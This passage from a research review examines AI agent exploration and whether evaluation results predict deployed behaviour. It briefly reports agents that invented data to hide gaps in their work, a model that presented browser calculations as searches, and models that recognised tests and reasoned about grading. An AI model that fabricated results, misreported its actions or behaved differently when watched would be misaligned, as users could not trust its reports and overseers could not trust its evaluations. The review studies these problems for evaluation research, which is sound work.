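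They then gave each explorer's notes to the same model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much its success on real tasks changed.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
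| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only finished tasks cut Qwen3-4B's coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. The trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped, on average, after about 7 to 12 of its 100 available steps.

The training still raised Qwen3-4B's average success on tasks in the three worlds from 23.4% to 73.9%. A model that has practised fetching objects in similar kitchens has little need to look around first, and it may also have become less likely to follow an open-ended instruction. But the model trained only on tasks did much worse when the researchers changed the household world by moving objects, altering what actions required and adding distractions.

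Failed runs of the task-trained model often went wrong just after an invalid action, when the agent tried the same thing again instead of looking for the reason. Repeated actions made up 63.4% of all actions in these runs, and the agent never recovered from an error. When Ye and colleagues added one round of exploration training, rewarded by coverage, for every five rounds of task training, the share of repeats fell to 24.9% and the rate of recovery rose to 20.1%. With this mixed training, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 77.2% of tasks, and on 79.5% if it could explore before starting.

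More exploring did not always help. Notes from the weaker explorers slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's success, presumably because they were incomplete and took up attention. After only 10 steps of exploration in the household world, even notes from an agent trained to explore did more harm than good. The 8.6-point gain from Claude Opus 4.5's notes shows how much thorough exploration can help a weak model, but not how much Opus would gain from exploring before its own tasks.

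*Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) reports a similar problem on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone. The researchers took small Qwen models trained in four different ways and had them explore without guidance on when to do so. Success fell in 8 of 12 comparisons, by as much as 4.9 points, and rose by at most 2.8 points in the others. They then rewarded a model for exploring where new information was likely to improve later decisions. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 82.1%, about 20 points above the best of the four earlier methods, and used at most 10 more steps per run on average. However, they also taught it to undo a wrong step and to keep a running summary of what it had seen, so better timing may account for only part of the gain.

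### Searching for the right item

Agents rarely have to look around a household without a task. More often, they have to find a particular item, such as a product or a message, and then do something with it. A record can show whether the agent ever reached the right item, which is simpler to check than the quality of every move.

For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites modelled on real shops, mail programs and similar services. The sites automatically record what each click achieves. In each of 1,800 tasks, exactly one item fits the description. An agent counts as having found that item if its page is the last item page the agent opens before taking its final action.

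| Agent | Found the item | Completed the task once found | Overall success | Relevant details seen | Clicks and other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% | 76.4% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% | 79.5% | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% | 80.3% | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.3% | 86.7% | 58.2% | 89.1% | 22.1 |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.7% | 96.8% | 19.7 |
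| Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% | 96.3% | 14.3 |

By these figures, roughly 60% to 86% of failures, depending on the agent, happened before the agent found the right item. The number of actions doesn't reliably show how well an agent explored. Anthropic's agent took the fewest actions and saw nearly all the relevant details, while UI-TARS took more than twice as many and missed a fifth of the details.

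To find the step where a run went wrong, Chung and colleagues matched failed runs with successful runs of the same task and looked for the last point at which both were in the same state. Runs parted there in one of three ways:

- Both agents kept working but took different actions. The failing agent's first wrong step was most often to open the wrong item's page.
- The successful agent finished and the failing one carried on. OpenAI's agent spent 64% of these extra actions opening more items and another 32% on new searches. Fara and GUI-Owl spent about half of theirs moving between pages.
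- The failing agent finished and the successful one carried on. It had usually skipped opening an item or looking at another page. In 10% to 16% of these cases, the three small agents had skipped a search.

The same agents sometimes explored too little and sometimes too much. When decoys looked identical to the right item in a list and differed only on their own pages, agents had to check more to find the right one. When the number of decoys rose from one to three, the two strongest agents lost about a tenth of their success at finding the item, and the other four lost between 26% and 49% of theirs.

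In *You Know What I Mean*, Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg (2026) tested agents on searches with vaguer clues. A programmer in a group chat mentions something like "the fix discussed yesterday", and the agent has to find the exact entry on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes. The agents were given 400 such references and could make about ten calls to search tools for each.

Here too, most failures happened during the search. In 70% to 92% of the stronger models' failed runs, the right entry never appeared in the results. When the right entry did appear, these models chose it 87% to 91% of the time. Several agents found almost nothing new after their first few calls, either because they stopped or because they kept running similar searches.

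More searching helped, with diminishing returns. On a subset of 280 references, Gemini 3 Flash was right 23% of the time with one call, 64% with six and 74% with sixteen. On the full set it had the best score, 67.0%, by searching widely and persistently. Its correct runs used 6.3 more calls on average than the shortest correct run by any agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.7, averaged only 0.25 extra calls and scored 63.25%. The difference between the two scores is small enough to be chance.

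Gemini's references cost about 6.5 cents each, compared with 38 cents for Claude Code, even though its extra calls made it look inefficient. An evaluator who limits spending might therefore favour the model that searches more, while a limit on the number of calls would favour models that search less.

### Trying a different approach

In research work there may be no single right item to find, and the agent has to decide whether to improve its current approach or try a different one. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, gave agents a pool of 665,000 training examples and asked them to pick 10,000 to train a model to answer questions about images. The agents wrote a program to select the examples, saw the trained model's test scores, and revised the program, ten times in all.

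The agents did well but explored narrowly. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 averaged 33.7 points, compared with 31.9 for random selection and 33.3 for the better of two published methods designed by people. In one run, Claude Code began by balancing the sources of the examples and scored 33.06. It then tried favouring long answers, which scored slightly lower. Its eight remaining attempts only adjusted how many examples came from each source, and the best scored 33.74.

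Some of that improvement may be luck. Scores for random selections had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the best of ten equally good selections would score nearly half a point above their average by chance.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether different instructions would broaden the search.

| Instructions to Claude Code | Attempts that tried a new kind of method | Average score | Highest score |
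|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 27% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| A list of possible strategies | 43% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 38% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| State the evidence and a hypothesis before each change | 34% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Adapt a published method every time | 67% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

When given optional advice, the agent described more ambitious methods but then implemented simple versions of them, such as another change of proportions. The agent tried new methods in most attempts only when it was required to adapt a published one. Only 20% of those attempts improved the score, compared with 30% under the plain instructions. After several failures, though, in one run the agent developed a method that kept examples that were hard for the model and dropped the very hardest as probable errors. This method scored 34.9, higher than the published methods scored with ten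 times as much data.

Results under this requirement also varied more, from 32.6 to 34.9, so the small rise in the average is not firm evidence that exploring more improves scores within ten attempts. A language model also judged which attempts counted as new. Kang and colleagues consider small adjustments a rational choice when time is short, which seems right. With plain instructions, average scores were still rising when they extended the sessions to 50 attempts, so the agents gained something from the extra attempts even without changing approach.

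Models also commonly settle near the first decent result in simpler tests. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searched for the highest point on a hidden curve, among other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B often committed early to a minor peak and used most of its remaining budget to measure points nearby. Simple programs that explored first and exploited later did better than the models in every task and at every budget.

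When measurements are noisy, repeating one can be sensible, because a high score may have been luck. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested how five models divide a fixed number of simulated laboratory measurements between new candidates and repeat tests of promising ones. Three models used most of their measurements on repeats. On an artificial set of candidates, another relied too readily on single measurements, and every model's final choice was worse than that of a basic scripted strategy. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, and on real protein data it helped two of them choose much better. Those two had apparently been unable to come up with new candidates to test, so telling them to explore more might not have helped.

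### Programming and office work

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, sorted the steps in 143,209 everyday programming runs by 117 models into types such as searching the code, editing files and running tests. Agents that solved similar shares of their tasks could differ substantially in how they explored, changed and checked the code, including how much they searched it. The scaffold and the amount of reasoning both affected these habits, so a habit seen in a record reflects both the model and its set-up.

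Current models show the same variety. *CrossSWE* (2026) examines tasks that require changes to several codebases at once. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to find the relevant code and start editing early, often with large changes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash spent longer reading the code and tracing its connections, then alternated between small edits and tests. The longer runs were not consistently more successful. An agent may edit early because it commits too soon, as small models seem to, or because it already knows enough to begin, and the record of actions alone doesn't always show which.

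Comparing agents with people would help to judge how much searching such work needs, but there is little evidence. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) presents what it calls the first direct comparison of people and agents on the same tasks, covering data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. People and agents often followed a similar broad sequence of steps. The main difference was that agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual design, while people mostly used on-screen menus and windows.

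This probably affects what people and agents find. Someone who scrolls through a spreadsheet may notice an odd column without looking for it, whereas a program that calculates an average returns only the average. The agents of 2025 also produced worse work than people and often hid gaps by making up data. An agent that invents a missing figure has stopped looking for the real one, but training that rewards finished-looking work could cause even an agent that searches well to do this. No published study appears to have counted how many different approaches people and agents try on the same office or programming job. The closest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, where people tried things without a particular hypothesis more often than agents did.

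## Whether evaluation results carry over to deployed agents

An evaluation run shows how an agent explored in one set-up. Evaluators usually want to know how the agent will behave in deployment, often with different instructions, tools and limits. If those differences change how it explores, its test results may be a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

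1. How an agent explores depends on its prompt, scaffold, budget and feedback.
2. Evaluations and deployments differ in these.
3. How an agent explores affects the result that the evaluation measures.
4. Therefore, the result may not hold for the deployed agent.

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make this argument more generally. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffold (including the prompt) and C is the context (such as the users, the kind of task and the human oversight). In their example, two medical assistants use the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction straight away, while the other's scaffold requires the model to first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. Testing the model alone would not reveal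 this difference.

Experiments on exploration itself support the first premise well. In grid maps, an instruction to explore and a memory aid both reduced wasted moves. Agents that selected training data tried new kinds of methods much more often when they had to adapt a published method each time.

Exploration also affects results, but not on every task. Gemini 3 Flash found far more of the right GitHub entries when it could make more search calls, so a limit on calls would greatly change its score. The data-selection agents had nearly the same average score no matter how many kinds of method they tried. An evaluator therefore has to check the third premise for each task.

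Even if all the premises hold, the ranking of agents may carry over to deployment when their scores do not. If a smaller budget lowers every agent's score by the same amount, the best agent in the test will still be the best in deployment. The ranking can change only if the smaller budget affects some agents more than others.

### How people use deployed agents

Two studies by Anthropic show how much ordinary use can differ from a test. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. In early January 2026, only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes.

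When Claude Code stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar pattern in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four rounds, each with one prompt from the user and around ten actions by the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out.

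In most tests, the agent works alone and must choose its own approach. In an ordinary Claude Code session, the user often makes that choice, so an agent that commits to an approach too early might do better in deployment than in the test. The user also affects how much the agent does between prompts. A novice's prompt led to about five actions on average, and an expert's to about twelve. The study left out unattended runs, which account for a substantial share of use and are probably more like most tests.

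The second premise therefore holds for at least one widely used agent, but neither study measures exploration. Anthropic classifies 14% of sessions as planning or exploring, but this label describes the purpose of the session, such as understanding an existing program. It does not show whether the agent chose actions in order to learn from them. The number of actions and the length of a run do not measure exploration either, because an agent can spend an hour on one idea or try five in a minute.

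### Results at larger budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested whether larger token budgets change the results of cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that success rates kept rising up to the institute's limit of 50 million tokens per run. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and models released in November 2025 gained more from large budgets than older models.

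A small token budget can also lead evaluators to underestimate how long a task a model can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses the 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on its cybersecurity tasks, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. On simulated attacks of this kind, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

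These results show that a low score at a small token budget may be a poor guide to what an agent could do with a larger one. They don't show that the agent used the extra tokens to explore, since it could also have used them to carry out a plan, check its work or reason at greater length. AISI found that the number of tokens needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a person would need, even when it counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens. This suggests that long tasks require a lot of work, so an agent that knew the right approach from the start would still run out of tokens on some of them.

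Feedback is more closely tied to exploration, because an agent can use it to decide when to abandon an approach. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The agents could submit answers repeatedly, and after each submission a prompt invited them to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. In one condition, the agents learned whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other, they learned only that the scaffold had saved the answer.

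Repeated submissions improved results on all five benchmarks. Feedback helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. McFadyen and colleagues think feedback matters most where it can guide further search. This is plausible, but the benchmark scores do not measure how often an agent switched approach rather than only correcting a detail.

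Many deployed agents get no feedback on whether to keep looking. A researcher who asks an agent a hard question, for example, usually doesn't know the answer, so nobody tells the agent to continue. Deployed agents are more likely to get the same feedback as in an evaluation if the task itself provides it, as when a program passes its tests or a login succeeds.

The right token budget also depends on the deployment. Someone determined to break into a network might realistically spend 50 million tokens, since AISI paid only about $10 per run on average at that limit. But if a Claude Code user checks in after a minute, a test at that budget would overstate how far the agent gets before the user intervenes. More tokens also don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the performance of every model AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget.

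### The same model in different scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting, the second wrote a plan before acting, and the third used the model as planner, actor and reviewer. Starace ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5, up to three times per question.

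On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, excluding runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. Stronger models were not consistently less sensitive to the scaffold, so the problem may persist as models improve.

The two scaffolds that planned first made fewer tool calls on the harder questions but recovered from mistakes more often. This suggests the scaffolds changed how the agents searched as well as how often they succeeded. But the simplest scaffold also had a different web tool, which may explain some of the difference between scaffolds. All the models ran without extended reasoning, so the difference could be larger or smaller for agents that reason before acting.

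Coding agents show similar differences. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran open models on 500 real programming problems in four scaffolds, with a limit of 100 turns. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by two of these models and by the general models that other developers had trained further to make them.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
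|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, trained from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Both trained models had learned from records of agents working in OpenHands, and both did best there. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training in one scaffold teaches a model habits that work less well in others. The trained models' scores did vary more across scaffolds than the general models' scores, measured in percentage points. But plain Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its OpenHands score in mini-swe-agent, while the Nebius model lost 59%, so training is unlikely to be the whole cause of these drops.

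The researchers say that scaffolds shape several of an agent's habits, including when it stops exploring and starts acting, but they do not measure that habit separately. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because the scaffold could not read the format of the model's commands. An evaluator who saw only the score might have attributed it to a lack of skill or persistence.

### Ranking models and ranking agents

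*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) helps to show which rankings hold when the scaffold changes. It uses 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to estimate how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete agents (a given model in a given scaffold), but between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark, for rankings of the underlying models. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which of two finished agents is better but a poor guide to which model would be better in a new scaffold.

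For models, the formula is:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task) / T + V(model × scaffold) / S + V(rest) / (T × S)]

V stands for variance, T is the number of tasks and S is the number of scaffolds. V(model) is the variance from lasting differences between models, and V(model × scaffold) is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better. If both are 4 and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, an unlimited number of tasks cannot raise reliability above 4 / (4 + 4/2), or about 0.67. With eight scaffolds, the limit is 4 / (4 + 4/8), or about 0.89.

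In the real data, adding any number of tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. Most of the benchmarks with detailed figures used only two or three scaffolds. The high reliability figures for complete agents apply only to further tasks like those in the benchmark, so they don't show that the ranking would hold for the jobs people actually give the agents.

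A scaffold can remove the model's choices from the test altogether. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold decided when to retry, when to fetch another page and when to submit. Two leading models each scored 97.5, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring program also checked the form of the submission without comparing it with the correct records.

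Zhang and colleagues then left those decisions to the models and scored the records for accuracy. The scores of eight models now ranged from 0.000 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both changes were needed to reveal the differences. If a scaffold decides whether to try again or move on, the score gives no information about how the model would explore without the scaffold.

### What logs reveal

A log is a record of everything an agent received, did and submitted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that scores alone cannot show whether a test measured what it was meant to. Their main case is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

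The researchers used logs to find faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong data or a marking scheme that contradicted the airline's policy. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An evaluator could easily have blamed the original score on agents giving up too soon.

Evaluators can also learn from logs that wide searching has inflated a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases of agents finding the answers to cybersecurity tests in blog posts. A deployed agent facing a new system would find no such post, so in these cases better exploration in the test makes the score a worse guide to deployment.

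Log analysis has its own sources of error. Long logs usually require a language model to label what happened, and the model can mistake a repeated attempt for a new approach. The researchers recommend writing down exact criteria, then having people check the labels on logs that weren't used to develop them. They also warn against inferring a cause from a pattern in the logs. If successful runs contain more searches, searching may have helped, or the agent may have had easier tasks that allowed it to search more.

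### A route found in 2% of runs

Suppose an agent has an unusual way of completing a task and uses it in 2% of runs. An evaluator who runs the task 10 times has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of seeing it at least once. In 10,000 deployed runs, it will appear about 200 times.

| Number of runs | Chance of seeing the route at least once | Expected number of times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 |
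| 50 | 64% | 1 |
| 150 | 95% | 3 |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 200 |

In this example, the agent explores the same way in the test and in deployment, so the test misses the route only because it has too few runs. Ten runs without the route are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, since at that rate ten runs would still miss it about 5% of the time.

More runs would solve this problem, but they can be expensive. At AISI's average cost of about $10 per run, 150 runs of one task would cost $1,500, and doing the same for 70 tasks would cost $105,000. Repetition is impractical for much rarer behaviour. Evaluators would need about 600,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a route that an agent takes once in 200,000 runs.

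Repeating a test cannot correct for a difference between how the agent explores in the test and how it explores in deployment. If the route takes at least 60 steps and the test stops after 40, the agent will never complete it in any number of test runs. If a deployed prompt encourages the agent to look for alternatives and raises the rate from 2% to 6%, the expected number of cases triples to 600. Repeating the original test would only give a better estimate of the 2%.

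The calculation also assumes that every run has the same chance of producing the route. The 2% might instead come from one kind of job that makes up 2% of the work and produces the route every time. Ten repeats of a different job would then never reveal it. An evaluator therefore needs a variety of tasks as well as repeats of each one.

### When averages mislead

An average score can hide differences in how an agent explores from run to run. Suppose an agent finds a good approach in half its runs and scores 90, but settles on a poor one in the other half and scores 10. Its average is 50, the same as that of an agent that scores 50 every time.

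The two agents have the same average but would respond differently to changes in deployment. If the user can run each agent three times and keep the best result, the first has an 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) chance of scoring 90, while the second still scores 50. If a better prompt leads the first agent to the good approach in 80% of runs, its average rises to 74, even though it carries out each approach no better than before.

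Language models do produce such splits, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did when they chose between two helpers. Averaged over those runs, their choices would look balanced, even though hardly any single run was.

In deployment, an agent's worst run may also matter more than its average, for example if a company processes records without checking them. In the trade-record test, Zhang and colleagues ranked GPT-4o fifth of eight models by average score, but its worst score was 0.00. Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

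### Comparing predictions with deployed behaviour

OpenAI has directly compared how models behave in testing and in deployment, though it did not study exploration. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response from each and had a new model write a replacement. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool, appeared in these replacements and in real use after the new model's release. The comparison covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

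OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used simulated deployment to estimate how often models would misbehave after release. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, and the two methods could be compared, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for tests built from difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change gave similar accuracy overall, because many rates had hardly changed.

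The simulation's largest error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, while differences between old and new conversations mattered less. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the environment.

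This method works better for single responses than for exploration. An agent's tenth action depends on what it found with its first nine, so a record from an earlier agent can put the new one in situations it might never have reached by itself. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) has the same problem because it compares agents through shared records instead of new runs.

Williams and colleagues also simulated the work of coding agents, using about 120,000 records from OpenAI employees. A second language model, with access to the original record and the program files, simulated the results of the agent's commands. When this simulator had all the available aids, another model trying to tell the real record from the simulated one did no better than chance. But the researchers note that the original record is less useful when the new agent takes a very different path. Agents that explore in new ways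 are therefore among the hardest to simulate.

None of the usage studies or comparisons described here measures whether an agent explores as much in deployment as it did in a test. There is strong evidence that settings change results and that some settings change exploration, but it is still an inference that a change in exploration has made a published evaluation misleading about a deployed agent.

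### Does it matter whether agents explore like people?

An agent does not have to explore like a person for its evaluation results to carry over to deployment. A test of a delivery robot is still valid if the robot takes routes that no courier would choose, provided it takes the same routes on real deliveries. If an evaluation uses the same model, scaffold, prompt, tools and budget as the deployment, on similar tasks, it captures how the agent explores, however strange that is.

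In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) distinguish two assumptions: that a model behaves similarly across scaffolds, and that it behaves similarly across situations. They criticise tests that ask a model what it would do, but agentic evaluations can rely on the same assumptions. An evaluation that uses the deployed scaffold does not need the first assumption, but it still needs the second, because no test includes every situation that users will create.

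Human behaviour matters mainly when evaluators use it to fill gaps in their evidence. For example, an evaluator might conclude that an agent probably can't find a certain route because it failed in ten attempts and a competent person would have succeeded. That would be a mistake if the agent tends to repeat its first idea, since it could find the route quickly if it started with a different one.

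Other causes, such as a model's awareness of being tested, may also distort results more than exploration does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of tests of whether models behave as intended. A model that behaves well because it expects to be graded may behave differently in real use, even with the same scaffold and budget.

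Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of ordinary tests, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. The tests covered programming and mathematics as well as safety, and often contained telltale details such as exam-style questions.

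A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also looked for reasoning about oversight or grading in what the model wrote to itself. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of safety tests. The rate was below 1% in some other tests, so such reasoning is likely to distort safety results more than scores for programming or mathematics.

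A model that suspects it is being tested may also explore differently. It might avoid an option it would try elsewhere, or search for clues about how the evaluator will grade it. In either case, encouraging more exploration would not make the test realistic.

### What evaluators can do

The simplest improvement is to test the agent that people will use, with its scaffold, instructions, tools and feedback. If others will build their own scaffolds around the model, the evaluator should try several and report how much the results vary. An untested scaffold may affect different models differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that instructions to help users check answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's.

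Evaluators should also report results at several budgets, up to the largest that a likely user would pay for. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, it is only a lower limit on what the agent can do. Agents that know their budget need separate runs at each one, because they may adjust their behaviour to the limit, and their progress partway through a long run may then not match their score at a smaller budget. The small models with a broken search tool, for example, tended to put off answering until their last allowed action.

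An evaluator could also compare the deployed prompt with one that encourages the agent to try alternatives and one that names a suitable approach. Suppose the agent succeeds in 10 of 50 runs with the deployed prompt, 25 with encouragement to explore and 40 when told the approach. It can evidently carry out the approach in most runs but often fails to find it. If it instead succeeds in about 10 runs under all three prompts, exploration is probably not the main problem.

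To check this explanation, the evaluator also needs a measure of coverage, such as the number of distinct approaches an agent tried or the share of relevant files it opened. The measure should fit the task, because opening every file is wasteful when the fault is obvious. If the score rises with a larger budget, wider coverage points towards exploration, while unchanged coverage suggests that the agent used the extra budget to carry out the work. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) measures performance throughout a run in environments whose rules can change without warning, so it can show whether an agent notices a change and starts exploring again.

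Results should include the number of runs per task, the share of runs that took each main approach, and the average and worst outcomes. Ten runs may be enough to compare common approaches, but not to rule out one that an agent takes 2% of the time. If a rare approach would have serious consequences, evaluators can also build tasks that make it more likely, but they shouldn't present its frequency in those tasks as its frequency in deployment.

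Developers can record their predictions before release and then apply the same measures to real use, as OpenAI did for misbehaviour. *TraceDance* (2026) builds tests of agent behaviour from records of deployed agents, which could make the tasks more realistic. Existing studies do not directly compare exploration in tests with exploration in deployment. Developers could do so by counting the distinct approaches agents take in each, while protecting users' privacy.

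## How exploration changes the risks of open-ended tasks

Risk has two meanings that are easy to confuse when discussing exploration. In research on decisions, it usually means uncertainty about a payoff, so someone who prefers a sure £40 to a coin flip for £100 is risk-averse. In safety work, it means the chance that an action harms others. An agent can take one kind of risk without the other. In 2025, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet nearly all their points in a gambling task, which endangered nobody. An agent that runs the same familiar command every night faces little uncertainty, but it may be deleting other people's files.

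### The hot stove effect

A learner that avoids an option after a bad result, like the greedy player in the two-button example, can't find out whether the result was bad luck. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then stays away from cold ones too. A learner that overrates an option tends to correct its mistake, because it keeps choosing the option and soon sees its ordinary results. Learning from experience is therefore biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if the learner doesn't dislike risk.

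Suppose a safe option always gives 0.4 points, and a risky one gives 1 point with probability 0.55 and otherwise nothing. The risky option is better, averaging 0.55 points. A greedy learner is given the safe option's value and tries the risky one once. In 45% of cases it gets nothing, switches to the safe option and never returns, losing an average of 0.15 points per choice from then on. If the experimenter makes it try the risky option twice before deciding, it switches at that point only when both tries fail, which happens in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20% of cases.

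Many of these learners seem to prefer a sure payoff when judged only by their later choices, although their rule does not account for risk.

The 20% figure overstates the benefit of two forced tries, because a learner that keeps trying after them can still give up after a later run of failures.

| Forced tries of the risky option | Learners that drop it straight afterwards | Learners that ever drop it |
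|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 2 | 20% | 54% |
| 3 | 43% | 54% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% |

The last column assumes an endless game and a learner that stays with the risky option when the averages are equal. The third try makes no difference in the long run, because a learner whose first two tries failed has an average of at most 0.33 after the third, which is still below 0.4. Even after ten forced tries, more than a quarter of learners end up with the worse option.

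Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains when a bad start leads to fewer tries instead of complete avoidance. In his example, the option's true average is 0. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the ten later samples bring the expected overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single later sample brings the expected overall average up only to −2/3. Because later samples correct a lucky start more than an unlucky one, learners underrate the option on average, even though each one just averages what it has seen.

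The bias fades as samples accumulate. Learners that update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires are right on average, but Denrell shows that most of them still end up underrating the option when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed.

Denrell says the effect has good experimental support in people. Researchers have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, because someone who distrusts a stranger rarely finds out whether the stranger would have behaved well.

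Denrell and March also found that people who learn more slowly and remember less reliably are more willing to try risky and new things, but also stay longer with options that really are bad. A language model that reads its whole history in the prompt does not forget in this way. If it chooses greedily, it might therefore avoid risky and new options more than a forgetful person would, but this is a guess.

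### Whether language models show the effect

No published experiment appears to have tested language models directly for the hot stove effect. A good test would have a model choose repeatedly between a sure payoff and a risky option that is better on average. In one version, the model would see only the payoff of the option it chose. In a second version, it would see both payoffs after every choice. If the model took the risky option less often in the first version, the likely cause would be missing information rather than a dislike of risk.

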